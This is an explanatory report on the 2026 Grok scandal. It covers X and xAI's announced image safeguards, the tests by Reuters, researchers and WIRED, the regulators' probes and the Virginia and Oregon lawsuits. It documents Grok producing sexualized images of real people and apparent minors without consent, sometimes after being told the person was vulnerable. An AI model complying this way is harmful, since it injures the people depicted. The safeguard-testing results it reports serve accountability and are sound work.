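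X Safety addressed this the same day by announcing that the @Grok account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing. DW attributes the announcement to X's safety team, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026) attributes it to xAI. X Safety said that X would "continue to have zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The announcement implied that the earlier safeguards had not been enough, since a company has no reason to block something its product already refuses to do. But the word "continue" presented the policy as unchanged.

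### Which explanation lasted

The companies' explanation changed over the first half of January. On 3 January they attributed the problem to users who made illegal content. By 11 January X had reportedly acknowledged to India that there were lapses in moderation, and on 14 January Musk spoke of bugs while X Safety announced technical restrictions. Failed safeguards had been mentioned before 3 January, but only in text that Grok generated.

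Musk blamed users when he remarked that Grok acts only on request. X Safety blamed them again in a statement on 23 November 2026, saying that people had deliberately broken the terms of service and that the company had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections.

xAI had handled an earlier scandal differently. In July 2025 it publicly apologized after Grok posted antisemitic and extremist content, and attributed the posts to a system update, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025). An update is something a company does to its own product and can reverse. The image editor was a feature that X had just opened to everyone, and for the most part it was doing what users asked. To apologize for that, the companies would have had to say that Grok should have refused.

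## What safeguards were announced, and how were they meant to work?

X restricted Grok's image tools twice in January 2026. On 9 January it limited image generation by the @Grok account to paying users. On 14 January X Safety announced that the account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, and that Grok on X would not generate such pictures in places where they are illegal. X Safety also repeated that X removes prohibited posts and acts against the accounts that post them. It announced no such measures for Grok's own app and website, where people could also make and edit images.

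### The paywall of 9 January

Users learned of the first restriction when the @Grok account began answering requests for pictures with a message that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". Most users lost access to the feature, according to Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026). It had previously been free on X up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). People could still generate pictures in the standalone app without subscribing.

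A paywall checks whether a user has a subscription, not what the user has requested. A subscriber's request still goes to the image model, and the paywall doesn't make the model any less likely to fulfill it. The paywall therefore blocks even harmless requests from free users, but a subscriber can still get a picture of a coworker in a bikini unless another safeguard stops it. The British prime minister's spokesperson raised a similar objection within hours, saying that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". A European Commission spokesperson said in heise's *British government on handling Musk's AI Grok*, "Paid membership or unpaid membership, we don't want to see such images."

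The paywall reduced the number of people who could request images, which matters when much of the harm comes from many people copying one another's requests. X Safety gave a different reason on 14 January, writing that limiting the feature to subscribers would help ensure that people who abused the account "can be held accountable". Subscribers have payment details on file, so X or the police should find it easier to identify them, and knowing that may deter some people.

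Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that this argument wasn't convincing. Payment details don't reliably prove who someone is, and identifying an offender after the picture exists doesn't limit what the model will make. Ashley St. Clair said many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users, whose details X was supposed to have. If she is right, having those details on file did not deter them.

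Being able to trace who requested an image also helps only if someone is willing to act on that information. If a bikini edit of an adult broke no law, the police would have no reason to ask who requested it, and any penalty would depend on X's own rules.

### The wording of the 14 January statement

X Safety published the second set of restrictions late on Wednesday, 14 January. *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* (Peters, 2026) reproduces the central passages, which come under two headings, one for the @Grok account and one for the geoblock.

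Under the first heading, X Safety wrote that it had "implemented technological measures to prevent the Grok account from allowing" users to edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It added that this applied to all users, including paid subscribers. As worded, the restriction covers everyone who makes a request to the Grok account, but not other ways of using Grok. These passages don't mention the app or the website.

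X Safety did not say whether the "technological measures" checked the request, the finished picture or both, so a reader of the statement couldn't tell what mistakes to expect.

The sentence is also badly written. Read literally, it means the account can't edit a photograph of someone already wearing a bikini, even to brighten the colors. X Safety must have meant edits that put people into revealing clothing, and news organizations generally understood it that way. But accurate wording would help the company if it later has to show that it kept its promise.

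X Safety then wrote that creating and editing images through the account were "now only available to paid subscribers". The statement presented this paywall, which dated from the previous week, as an additional layer of protection. Again, the wording covered only the @Grok account. The morning after the announcement, free users could still reach the editing tool through the "Edit image" button on X, as well as on Grok's website and app, according to the Associated Press report carried in PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026).

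The block on edits seems to have been running before X Safety announced it. Peters notes that The Telegraph had reported on Tuesday, 13 January that Grok was censoring its responses to requests such as "put her in a bikini". Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* on Wednesday afternoon, hours before the statement, that the chatbot was rejecting requests from both free and paying users. They understood the change to affect the European Union and the United Kingdom. The statement gives no regional limit for edits by the account, so X may have started there and extended the block later.

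Some news coverage could make the safeguards seem broader or narrower than announced. Bloomberg Law's headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), covers every version of Grok, though the article explains that the changes apply to users on X. PBS's headline makes the announcement sound like only a geoblock, but X Safety put no geographical condition on its restriction of the Grok account's edits. The Washington Times (2026) was more careful and referred to "the X version" of the chatbot.

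### The geoblock

X Safety also announced a geoblock to stop all users from generating images of real people in swimwear, underwear or similar clothing where such images are illegal. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the announcement as applying the block "via the Grok account and in Grok in X".

The geoblock covers more of X than the block on edits does, but only in some countries or regions. X Safety didn't define "Grok in X", which presumably means the private Grok tab and perhaps the "Edit image" button too. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the two measures as a worldwide block on altering pictures of real people and a local block on generating them. That fits the wording for the @Grok account. In the Grok tab, the geoblock applies to edits only if "generate" includes editing a photograph. It probably does, because an edited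 picture is also a newly generated one, but X Safety used separate words for editing and generating elsewhere in the same statement. Either way, neither restriction applied to someone using the tab in a place without the geoblock.

X Safety did not list the places where it considered the images illegal. Laws differ on whether making such a picture is an offense or only sharing it, and on how much of the body it must show. Peters reports that Britain was about to bring into force a law against creating non-consensual intimate deepfakes. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, and people usually interpret "intimate" there to mean nude, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A bikini picture that an American user made in private could therefore be lawful under that act, in which case the geoblock would apply only if another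 law prohibited the picture.

A geoblock depends on where the user is, but the harm falls on the person in the picture. If a man in a country without the block requests an image of a woman in Britain, the block doesn't protect her, even if all her friends are in Britain and see the result. There is still a reasonable argument for following local law, since X operates in countries that disagree about what to prohibit.

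In *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*, SWGfL, a British online safety charity, called the restrictions "not trivial" but objected that people still had to depend on a platform's goodwill after the abuse had happened. It also pointed to a gap in the law. The British government had said its planned ban on nudification apps would cover only those whose primary purpose was nudification, which would probably exclude a general chatbot like Grok.

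### Musk's standard for imaginary adults

Musk described a different rule in a post the same day, allowing upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. In the text embedded by Popular AI, he compared the limit to what viewers can see in R-rated movies on Apple TV, called this "the de facto standard in America" and said it would vary elsewhere according to the law.

Musk wrote about Grok in general, whereas X Safety's restrictions applied to X. His post is therefore the closest to a statement about the app that day, and it implies that Grok should not show real people topless anywhere. X Safety's ban on edits by the @Grok account was stricter, because it covered swimwear as well as nudity. Neither Musk nor X Safety said whether bikini edits were acceptable on the app and website. SpaceXSI's November 2026 statement also leaves this unclear, because it describes protections designed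 to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

Film ratings are also an odd guide to this problem, because an R rating concerns how much an audience may see, and the actors in the film have agreed to be in it. Musk's rule protects people from Grok by excluding real people, so the software has to recognize when a request involves one. An uploaded photograph is a strong sign that it does. A written description is harder to judge, because the person described may be invented or may be real, such as the user's neighbor.

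### Removing posts and suspending accounts

X Safety had already promised the remaining measure, removals and suspensions, on 3 January, and Indian officials had reported some on 11 January.

On 14 January X Safety restated this policy as continuing "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and "unwanted sexual content", in a passage TechCentral.ie quotes. Only the last of these could easily cover an adult in a bikini, and X Safety didn't define it or say whose objection makes sexual content unwanted. X Safety also said that X reports accounts seeking child sexual exploitation material to the police "as necessary". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company finally blocks nude image generation* points out that X did not explain when it would consider a report necessary.

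### Where each measure applied

The table combines X Safety's wording on 14 January with what the Associated Press found available to free users the next morning. "Not mentioned" means that X Safety announced no such restriction there, though Grok might still have refused some requests for other reasons.

| Measure | @Grok account | Grok tab and "Edit image" button on X | Grok's app and website |
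|---|---|---|---|
| Paywall (9 January) | Paying users only | Button still open to free users; tab not mentioned | Still open to free users |
| Block on editing real people into revealing clothing (14 January) | All users, in every country | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Geoblock on generating such images (14 January) | Only where the images are illegal | Only where the images are illegal, if "Grok in X" includes both | Not mentioned |
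| Removal of posts and action against accounts | Public replies | Images that somebody posts on X | Images that somebody posts on X |

Suppose a man with a free X account replies to a coworker's photo of herself in office clothes and asks the @Grok account to put her in a bikini.

Before 9 January, his request would have used part of a free daily allowance. There was no paywall yet, X had announced no block on this kind of edit, and the Grok account was complying with many similar requests, so the picture would probably have appeared under her post within moments. She could then have reported it and waited for X to decide.

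After 9 January, when a user asks the Grok account on X for a sexualized image of a real woman, it replies that he needs a subscription. If he doesn't want to pay, this request produces no image. If he already subscribes, the image appears in the same thread as it would have before, and the only difference is that X has his payment details.

After 14 January, the account is supposed to refuse him in any country, whether or not he pays. This is the first measure that responds to what he asked for. In the Grok tab, X Safety promised to refuse the same request only where the image would be illegal. It promised no refusals in the app or on the website, where reporters found that Grok would still make such pictures. Pictures made there would be private unless he shared them, so the announced measures were strongest where abuse had been most visible.

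The 35 attorney general offices that wrote to xAI that month called the measures "limited" but accepted that they appeared to have reduced the volume of images, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The offices asked for assurances that the safeguards would last.

### xAI's acceptable use policy

Some of what Grok produced during the wave had been against xAI's written rules for a year. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in effect from 2 January 2025, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualizing or exploiting children. On 2 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted that the pictures of minors in minimal clothing apparently broke this policy. xAI and X were therefore promising to enforce an existing rule when they said they would act against such images of children.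 The policy restricts what users may ask for, but it doesn't affect the pictures Grok produces unless xAI also builds the rule into the product.

The 2025 text was much less clear about adults in bikinis, since few people would call an ordinary bikini picture pornographic. The policy also banned violating a person's privacy or "right to publicity" (control over the use of one's name and likeness). That ban might have covered the edit, but a user would have had to work that out.

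A later version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), explicitly prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and otherwise altering a real person's likeness to show them in "an intimate or sexual context". Replacing office clothes with a bikini fits the first phrase fairly well and often fits the second.

The policy gives 14 August 2026 as its effective date, but its ban on nudifying is older. The ban appears in a copy from 12 July, according to *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *User Agreement to AUP Compliance* (2026) dates the policy's last update before August to 11 May. If both records are right, the ban was in the policy by 11 May, but they don't establish whether xAI added it then or earlier.

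The August text also forbids jailbreaking and attempts to generate content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction. The page now uses the name SpaceXSI, which Musk announced only in October, so the company must have edited the page after August without changing the date. An archived copy would therefore be better evidence of what users were told in, say, September.

In May 2026 xAI also published a procedure for people who find intimate images of themselves on Grok. *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) covers AI-generated pictures, including those in conversations. xAI promises to remove content that breaks its rules within 48 hours of a request, and people can report content without a Grok account. X describes a similar procedure for posts in *US Take It Down Act*. The attorneys general had pointed out in January that the Take It Down Act would soon require companies to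 honor removal requests. That requirement became enforceable in May, so the new procedures were probably more a legal obligation than a voluntary safeguard.

Jane Doe says X took until the third day, so forty-eight hours would have been faster. The procedure is less useful when a stranger alters someone's picture in private, because reporting starts with opening the chat or image, and the person pictured may never learn that it exists.

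### X's rules for users

X's new terms of service took effect on 15 January, the day after the statement, but they weren't a response to that week's pressure, because Roboin had already described them on 4 January. Besides making users responsible for the AI content they create, the terms treat prompts and Grok's outputs as the user's own content and prohibit jailbreaking, according to CryptoSlate's *How the new X terms of service gives Grok permission to use*. These changes help X blame and punish users but don't require Grok to refuse any request.

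On 27 January, X revised its rules for Britain only. Duong (2026), in *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, found that X had expanded its explanation of how automated systems protect children and added ways to complain under Britain's Online Safety Act. Most of the changes concerned children's exposure to sensitive content, which is a different problem from Grok making sexual pictures of children. Duong mentions no new limit on the image tools.

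X's policy on intimate images has changed much more. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021) prohibited posting or sharing intimate pictures of people without their consent, including pictures that put someone's face on another person's nude body. It did not address users who asked for such a picture and kept it to themselves. The *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026), dated August, also covers creating and manipulating images, and extends to any content that "sexualizes or exposes" an identifiable adult without explicit consent. Asking an AI tool for non-consensual intimate content is now a violation even if the tool refuses. X may have introduced some of these changes in versions between the two, so some may not be reactions to Grok.

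The penalties, however, have become less strict. In 2021 X wrote that it would "immediately and permanently suspend" an account it identified as the original poster of such material. In 2026 it wrote that it "may suspend" the account, after considering the severity of the violation and the user's record. Some discretion makes sense because a failed prompt can now break the rule, and a permanent ban for each one would be harsh. But the 2021 promise was closer to what most people would understand by zero tolerance.

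The 2026 policy treats any sexualization of people under 18 as a violation of the highest severity. For adults, it makes exceptions, including one for "political satire, memes, humor or non-sexual edits critical of public figures". X doesn't make clear whether "non-sexual" applies to the memes as well as the edits, so the exception might cover a sexualized joke about a politician.

X also treats signs of approval from the person in the picture, such as a friendly reply, as evidence of consent. If X can't tell whether the person consented and the picture isn't explicit, it may limit the post's visibility and wait to hear from the person or their representative before removing it. Bikini edits are the pictures most likely to be handled this way. Anyone can now report one, but a woman who hasn't seen the edited picture of herself can't confirm that she objects, and some people may still be able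 to view it in the meantime.

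## Did Grok stop making such images after the changes?

Grok did not stop making sexualized images of real people. They became much rarer in public replies on X after mid-January 2026, but journalists and researchers kept finding them, some from the @Grok account and others from the private chatbot or Grok Imagine.

The number of these images on X can fall because Grok refuses requests, because fewer users are able to ask, or because users have moved to Grok's app and website. News reports often treat a fall as a sign that Grok had begun to refuse. An image that someone made in the app doesn't show that the @Grok account was still complying. The evidence on each point comes from different people using different methods.

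### How far did the public images fall?

AI Forensics found that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire fell early on from about half to less than 10%. The paywall had already reduced the total number of images, so the number of revealing images fell by more than their share did. For example, if the account posted a quarter as many images as before and the revealing share dropped to a fifth of its old level, it would post a twentieth as many revealing images.

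AI Forensics' later figure covers 13 and 14 January, and X Safety announced its block on revealing edits late on the 14th. The figure therefore reflects the paywall and any refusals that began before the announcement, but it does not show whether the improvement lasted.

The attorneys general who wrote to xAI on 23 January accepted that the volume of such images appeared to have fallen, but they wanted assurances that the safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026). The press release gives no count of images, so the remark about volume seems to be an impression rather than a measurement. It names 33 offices, including Maryland's, while other accounts put the total at 35. California, which had opened its own investigation, is not on Maryland's list.

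xAI had met some of the attorneys general by then. Pennsylvania's, Dave Sunday, said he was encouraged by the company's willingness to hear their concerns. His statement appears in LegalReader's *Attorneys General Sue xAI After Grok Caught Generating Child Porn* (2026), which mistakenly describes the letter as a lawsuit. Two of the offices that signed it, Virginia's and Oregon's, did sue ten months later.

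The best evidence for the weeks after the letter comes from Fontana and colleagues, who collected about two million of the account's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Of these, 51,477 (2.5%) included an image Grok had generated. In Bouchaud's sample from late December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning the account asked for an image. Requests and finished images aren't strictly comparable, but making images had clearly become a much smaller part of what the account did.

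The number of abusive images must also have fallen a long way. In a sample of some 55,000 conversations a day, Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 in which the account had sexualized a real person, or about 41 a day. Conger and colleagues estimated that at the peak in January the account was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, roughly 5,000 times as many. To match that pace at the rate found in the sample, the account would have needed around 270 million conversations a day, more than two for each of the 117 million people who used Grok's AI features in March.

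The two groups defined their categories differently, and some pictures disappeared before the researchers could analyze them, but neither problem could explain such a large gap. The actual total is unknown because nobody outside the company knows what fraction of the account's conversations the sample included.

### Did the @Grok account still comply?

X Safety had said that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Fontana and colleagues gathered all their data after that announcement, and their 1,526 cases show that the account sometimes sexualized people.

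At random times each day, the researchers visited the page that lists the account's replies. An AI model examined every conversation that contained a generated image and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have requested and received a sexualized picture of a real person. A human annotator checked them all and rejected more than 1,100. The remaining cases make up 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations whose images the researchers could still retrieve.

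In 57 of the cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Leaving these out lowers the figure to 2.94%. For the rest, the researchers inferred a lack of consent from how users referred to someone else, although a user could have had that person's permission. A single annotator did the final check, to limit how many people saw the material. In an earlier trial, three annotators had sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

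The study covers only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so the 3% doesn't show what share of abusive requests Grok granted. Grok might have refused nearly all such requests or hardly any. The figure also isn't comparable with CCDH's 65% from January, because CCDH used a broader definition.

Not all of the 1,526 cases broke X Safety's promise, because the researchers' category is broader than edits to clothing. But about 60% involved more revealing clothes, which the January block was supposed to prevent.

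These cases appeared throughout the five weeks, usually as a low single-digit percentage of the day's image conversations. The share was above 4% on several days and slightly above 6% on one. If the cause had been a temporary fault that X then repaired, the cases would more likely have clustered in a short period.

A small group of users accounted for much of the abuse. The 1,526 conversations involved 839 people, but 170 repeat requesters were behind 56% of them. The nine most active were behind 20%, or about 34 conversations each in little more than five weeks. X had limited image generation to subscribers partly so that it could hold abusers accountable. These users should have been the easiest to identify, and any action X took against them was too slow.

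Most of the people in the pictures appeared to be women. Roughly a quarter seemed to be private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the AI model that sorted people by public role agreed with human annotators only about half the time. Musk was among the public figures users targeted most often.

In late 2025, before the wave, the team asked X for data under a European Union rule that gives researchers access to public information on large platforms. X declined, and the researchers instead used ten accounts created for the study, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules. These limits on access make it harder for outsiders to provide the proof of lasting safeguards that the attorneys general wanted.

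In April, NBC News reported finding dozens of AI-generated sexualized images of real women that people had posted to X in the previous month. The review confirms that such pictures were still reaching the public, but it is weaker evidence about the @Grok account, because a user can make a picture in the app and then post it on X. According to NewsX, the material included short videos and involved both Grok and Grok Imagine. Reporters found only dozens of images, but the much larger sample from February and March suggests that there were many more.

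### Did the chatbot, app and website still comply?

The restrictions had less effect outside public replies. AI Forensics had already found much more explicit material from Grok's website and app than from the account on X. On 19 January, its researchers were still finding images or videos made with Grok Imagine that appeared to show minors. The researchers reported these to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization whose reports platforms must prioritize under EU law. PBS reported that week that the new geoblock had not stopped the standalone app from generating explicit images.

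#### The Reuters test

Reuters ran the most informative test of the private chatbot and reported it on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine of its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked it to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Everyone pictured had agreed to take part, but the reporters told Grok that the people pictured had not consented.

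The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of reporters' first 55 requests (82%), made between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In a second batch, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 29 of 43 requests (67%).

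The lower rate in the second batch is only weak evidence that xAI had tightened the safeguards. With batches this small, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Some requests also followed up on earlier ones, which makes chance variation larger. Reuters asked X and xAI what they had changed between the batches. Neither answered the question, and xAI repeatedly sent the message "Legacy Media Lies".

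Grok produced no sexualized image in response to 24 of the 98 requests, but in only seven of those cases did it say the request was inappropriate. The other failures included generic errors, no response at all, and pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. A safeguard may have caused some of these, but a user who sees an ordinary error has no reason to think the request was wrong and may try again.

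Six of the nine reporters were men, which may have affected the result. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) describes safeguards that stopped the more obvious requests but remained flimsy. If Grok was stricter about images of women, the Reuters percentages would be too high for women and too low for men, but the Irish Examiner does not break the results down by sex.

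The same article distinguishes the chatbot from the public account, but does not say whether the reporters used the Grok tab on X, the app or the website. X Safety promised a geoblock for Grok in X and nothing for the app, so the results are hard to compare with its announcement. The reporters were in the United States and Britain. Creating an intimate image of someone without consent, or requesting one, became illegal in Britain only on 6 February, according to Ofcom (2026). X could therefore have argued in January that the geoblock did not yet apply there.

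Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images and typically warned against nonconsensual content. This shows that developers could make their products refuse these particular requests. Because the requests were nearly the same, this comparison is fairer than one between percentages from different tests. Reuters did not ask any of the chatbots for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok didn't generate any.

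#### What WIRED found in June

Explicit material was still available from Grok in June. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) examined images and videos of celebrities and at least one politician that users had made public through Grok Imagine. Some showed the person fully nude or performing sex acts. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) says the politician was a member of the US Congress and that some of the pictures were stylized and others photorealistic. One example involved Ashley St. Clair, who had sued xAI over similar images in January.

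Some of the material became unavailable and X removed some related posts for breaking its rules, but only after WIRED had found the pictures and asked about them. WIRED's review doesn't show how often Grok complied with such requests, because a public gallery doesn't include the requests it refused. Some of the pictures may have been made weeks earlier, though hosting them was still a failure.

There is little published evidence for the second half of the year. Fontana and colleagues' study came out in November, but its data end in March. The Record reports that the states allege Grok could still make non-consensual sexualized images when they sued. According to Popular AI, Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results shortly before filing.

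### What a set of requests can prove

The table lists the tests in date order, with reviews of images that people had already made.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Where | People shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | @Grok account | People of any kind | Under 10% of images showed minimal attire |
| 14–16 January | Irish Examiner (Reuters test) | Grok chatbot | Reporters who had agreed | 45 of 55 requests (82%) |
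| 19 January | AI Forensics | Grok Imagine | Suspected minors | Images still found; no rate |
| 27–28 January | Irish Examiner (Reuters test) | Grok chatbot | Reporters who had agreed | 29 of 43 requests (67%) |
| 19 February–27 March | Fontana and colleagues | @Grok account | Real people, almost all apparently without consent | 1,526 of 50,041 image conversations (3%) |
| March–April | NBC News | Posts on X | Real women | Dozens of images; no rate |
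| June | WIRED | Public Grok Imagine creations | Famous women | Explicit images and videos; no rate |

A single success is enough to disprove a claim that Grok cannot make such images, and Reuters had 74. But percentages such as 82% don't estimate how often Grok complied with other users, because the reporters designed their requests to find out where it would refuse. Ordinary users might ask for milder edits, or they might be more persistent than the reporters.

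A refusal is weaker evidence than a success, because image generators can respond differently to the same request. Suppose Grok produces an image for one abusive request in 20. A tester who made 20 independent requests would still have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting only refusals. It would take about 300 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and that result would apply only to the kinds of request tested and the version of Grok in use that day.

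Even a low compliance rate can produce many images on a service this large. If users made a million abusive requests and Grok granted 1%, it could produce sexualized images of ten thousand people. The @Grok account could therefore have become much safer than it was in early January and still have harmed many people.

### What have regulators decided about the fixes?

Regulators can demand internal records that outside testers never see, but neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has yet ruled on whether X's safeguards are good enough.

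On 15 January, the day after X announced its new measures, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" and kept its investigation open. Ofcom was responding to what X said it had done and had not yet determined whether the measures worked.

In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with one another or find through a search service. Images a chatbot makes privately for one person generally fall outside the Act unless they are pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI over those age checks. It therefore had less power over the private tools, where testers were getting the most explicit results, than over the public posts that had already declined.

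Ofcom also ran its own tests. Its *Transparency notice* says staff would use accounts and devices under Ofcom's control to study X, and Grok on X, in February and March. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, calls this work a behavioural audit. The audit took place in roughly the same weeks as the study by Fontana and colleagues, so Ofcom may have evidence for or against their findings.

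Ofcom's latest update, on 14 October, gives no results from the audit. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the case is still open and now focuses on X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom had found that some accounts could get past age limits on pornography under certain conditions, and X fixed the problem immediately. But that flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation, so the fix is little evidence of whether the image safeguards work. Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case against X and let the company respond. It expected to publish another update before the end of the year.

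Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, Ofcom reported, to examine how they developed and deployed Grok and whether they had put suitable safeguards in place. Its remit is broader in one respect, because data protection law applies to the use of someone's photograph even when the resulting picture stays private.

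The European Commission was more cautious than Ofcom about X's announcement, saying only that it would "carefully assess these changes". It opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation also covers X's use of Grok to recommend posts, according to a summary by the law firm RPC, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026).

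Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, X could be at fault for failing to assess the danger even if its later restrictions worked. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week, so Grok now has to comply with that too.

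California's attorney general announced an investigation in January. The Record mentioned the announcement when it covered the Virginia and Oregon suits in November, but reported no outcome.

In preliminary findings published shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, Canada's privacy commissioner said xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in adequate protections from the start, according to InternetUA. Five months after the new restrictions were announced, the commissioner had not yet seen evidence that they were effective, though this is weaker than a finding that they had failed.

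## What exactly do Virginia and Oregon say was misleading?

Virginia and Oregon allege that X and xAI claimed to protect people from sexualized images while Grok's safeguards were weak or missing. The states challenge as misleading X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation, xAI's rules against exploiting children, X Safety's announcement of 14 January 2026, and Musk's assurances that Grok could no longer make sexualized images. They allege that Grok could still make them when the states sued. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unlawful regardless of what the companies had said about it.

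Virginia and Oregon were the first US states to sue over the images, eight months after the city of Baltimore did. Attorney General Jay Jones filed Virginia's case in the Circuit Court for the City of Richmond, and Attorney General Dan Rayfield filed Oregon's in Multnomah County Circuit Court. According to Popular AI, both cases name the same four defendants: Space Exploration Technologies Corp., X Corp. and two companies that used to carry the xAI name and are now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. The states coordinated their filings, and Stanciuc reports that both hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general. However, the cases are separate and rest on different state laws, so one state could win and the other lose.

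### The statements the states object to

| Statement | Who made it, and when | State objecting | Why the state calls it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| X has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation | X, as a standing policy that X Safety repeated on 14 January 2026 | Both | Consumers did not get the protection it led them to expect |
| xAI prohibits the sexual exploitation of children | xAI, in its published policies | Oregon | Consumers did not get the protection it led them to expect |
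| Technological measures stop the @Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing | X Safety, 14 January 2026 | Both | Virginia: users could still make such images in the app and on the website. Oregon: later tests still produced sexualized images |
| X removes high-priority content, including CSAM and non-consensual nudity | X Safety, 14 January 2026 | Oregon | The announced measures did not fully solve the problem |
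| Grok can no longer generate such images | Musk, to the public and regulators (The Record gives no date) | Both | Grok could still generate them in November 2026 |

#### Zero tolerance and xAI's rules

Jones said xAI and X had repeatedly told consumers they were protected from abuse, and added, "That was false." To describe the scale of the abuse, both states rely on CCDH's estimates of about three million sexualized images, including about 23,000 apparently of children.

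How far those numbers contradict "zero tolerance" depends on what the phrase means. If it means that X keeps such material off the platform, even a small fraction of 23,000 images would show the claim to be wrong. X could answer that it means removing offenders whenever it finds them. To challenge that reading, the states would need evidence of what X did after the images appeared.

CCDH's check of 15 January found sexualized images of likely children still up on X the day after X Safety had said that X removes such content. Silverman reports that, according to the Oregon Department of Justice, nearly 30% remained up a week or more after they "were identified". Like The Record's "flagged", this wording confuses the age of a post with the time since someone found it, and the companies' lawyers will probably notice. Even when corrected, the finding is awkward for X, which had promised a week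 and a half before the check to remove illegal content of this kind.

xAI's rules raise a similar difficulty. Its acceptable use policy, which is probably among the policies Oregon means, had prohibited users from sexualizing children since January 2025. As a description of the rules, this was true throughout the wave. Oregon's argument is that a consumer who reads such a rule expects the product to apply it. Virginia makes a closely related claim when it accuses the companies of "misrepresenting that they implemented and enforced safeguards", a passage OPB quotes. With the word "enforced", Virginia can argue that a rule misled people even if it existed exactly as published.

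#### The announcement of 14 January

Virginia calls the January statements about edits to real people "false, deceptive or misleading". Its main reason is that users could still make non-consensual sexualized images through Grok's standalone app and website.

X Safety's sentence covered only the Grok account on X, so images made elsewhere don't make it false. Virginia has a stronger argument that the announcement gave a wrong impression. People who had read for two weeks that Grok was undressing women might reasonably have taken the announcement to mean that Grok had stopped, and several headlines that week described the change in roughly that way. The words "deceptive or misleading" allow this argument, since an accurate statement can still omit what its readers most need to know.

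Images from the @Grok account itself, such as those Fontana and colleagues found in February and March, would be more direct evidence. It isn't clear whether either state relies on their study.

Oregon points to tests and investigations after 14 January that found Grok could still generate sexualized images in some circumstances. Both complaints draw heavily on news reports, according to OPB. Such reports are enough to start a case, but at trial the states would probably have to prove the same facts through witnesses, test records, or the companies' own documents, which the states can demand as part of a lawsuit.

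#### Musk's assurances

According to The Record, the states allege that Musk assured the public and regulators that Grok could no longer generate such images. The article doesn't quote an assurance or identify the regulators. Musk's denial of 14 January was narrower, covering only naked images of minors and illegal requests. A court would need the exact words, because "Grok refuses illegal requests" and "Grok cannot make these images" are different claims. In many places a bikini edit of an adult is legal, so it would contradict only the second.

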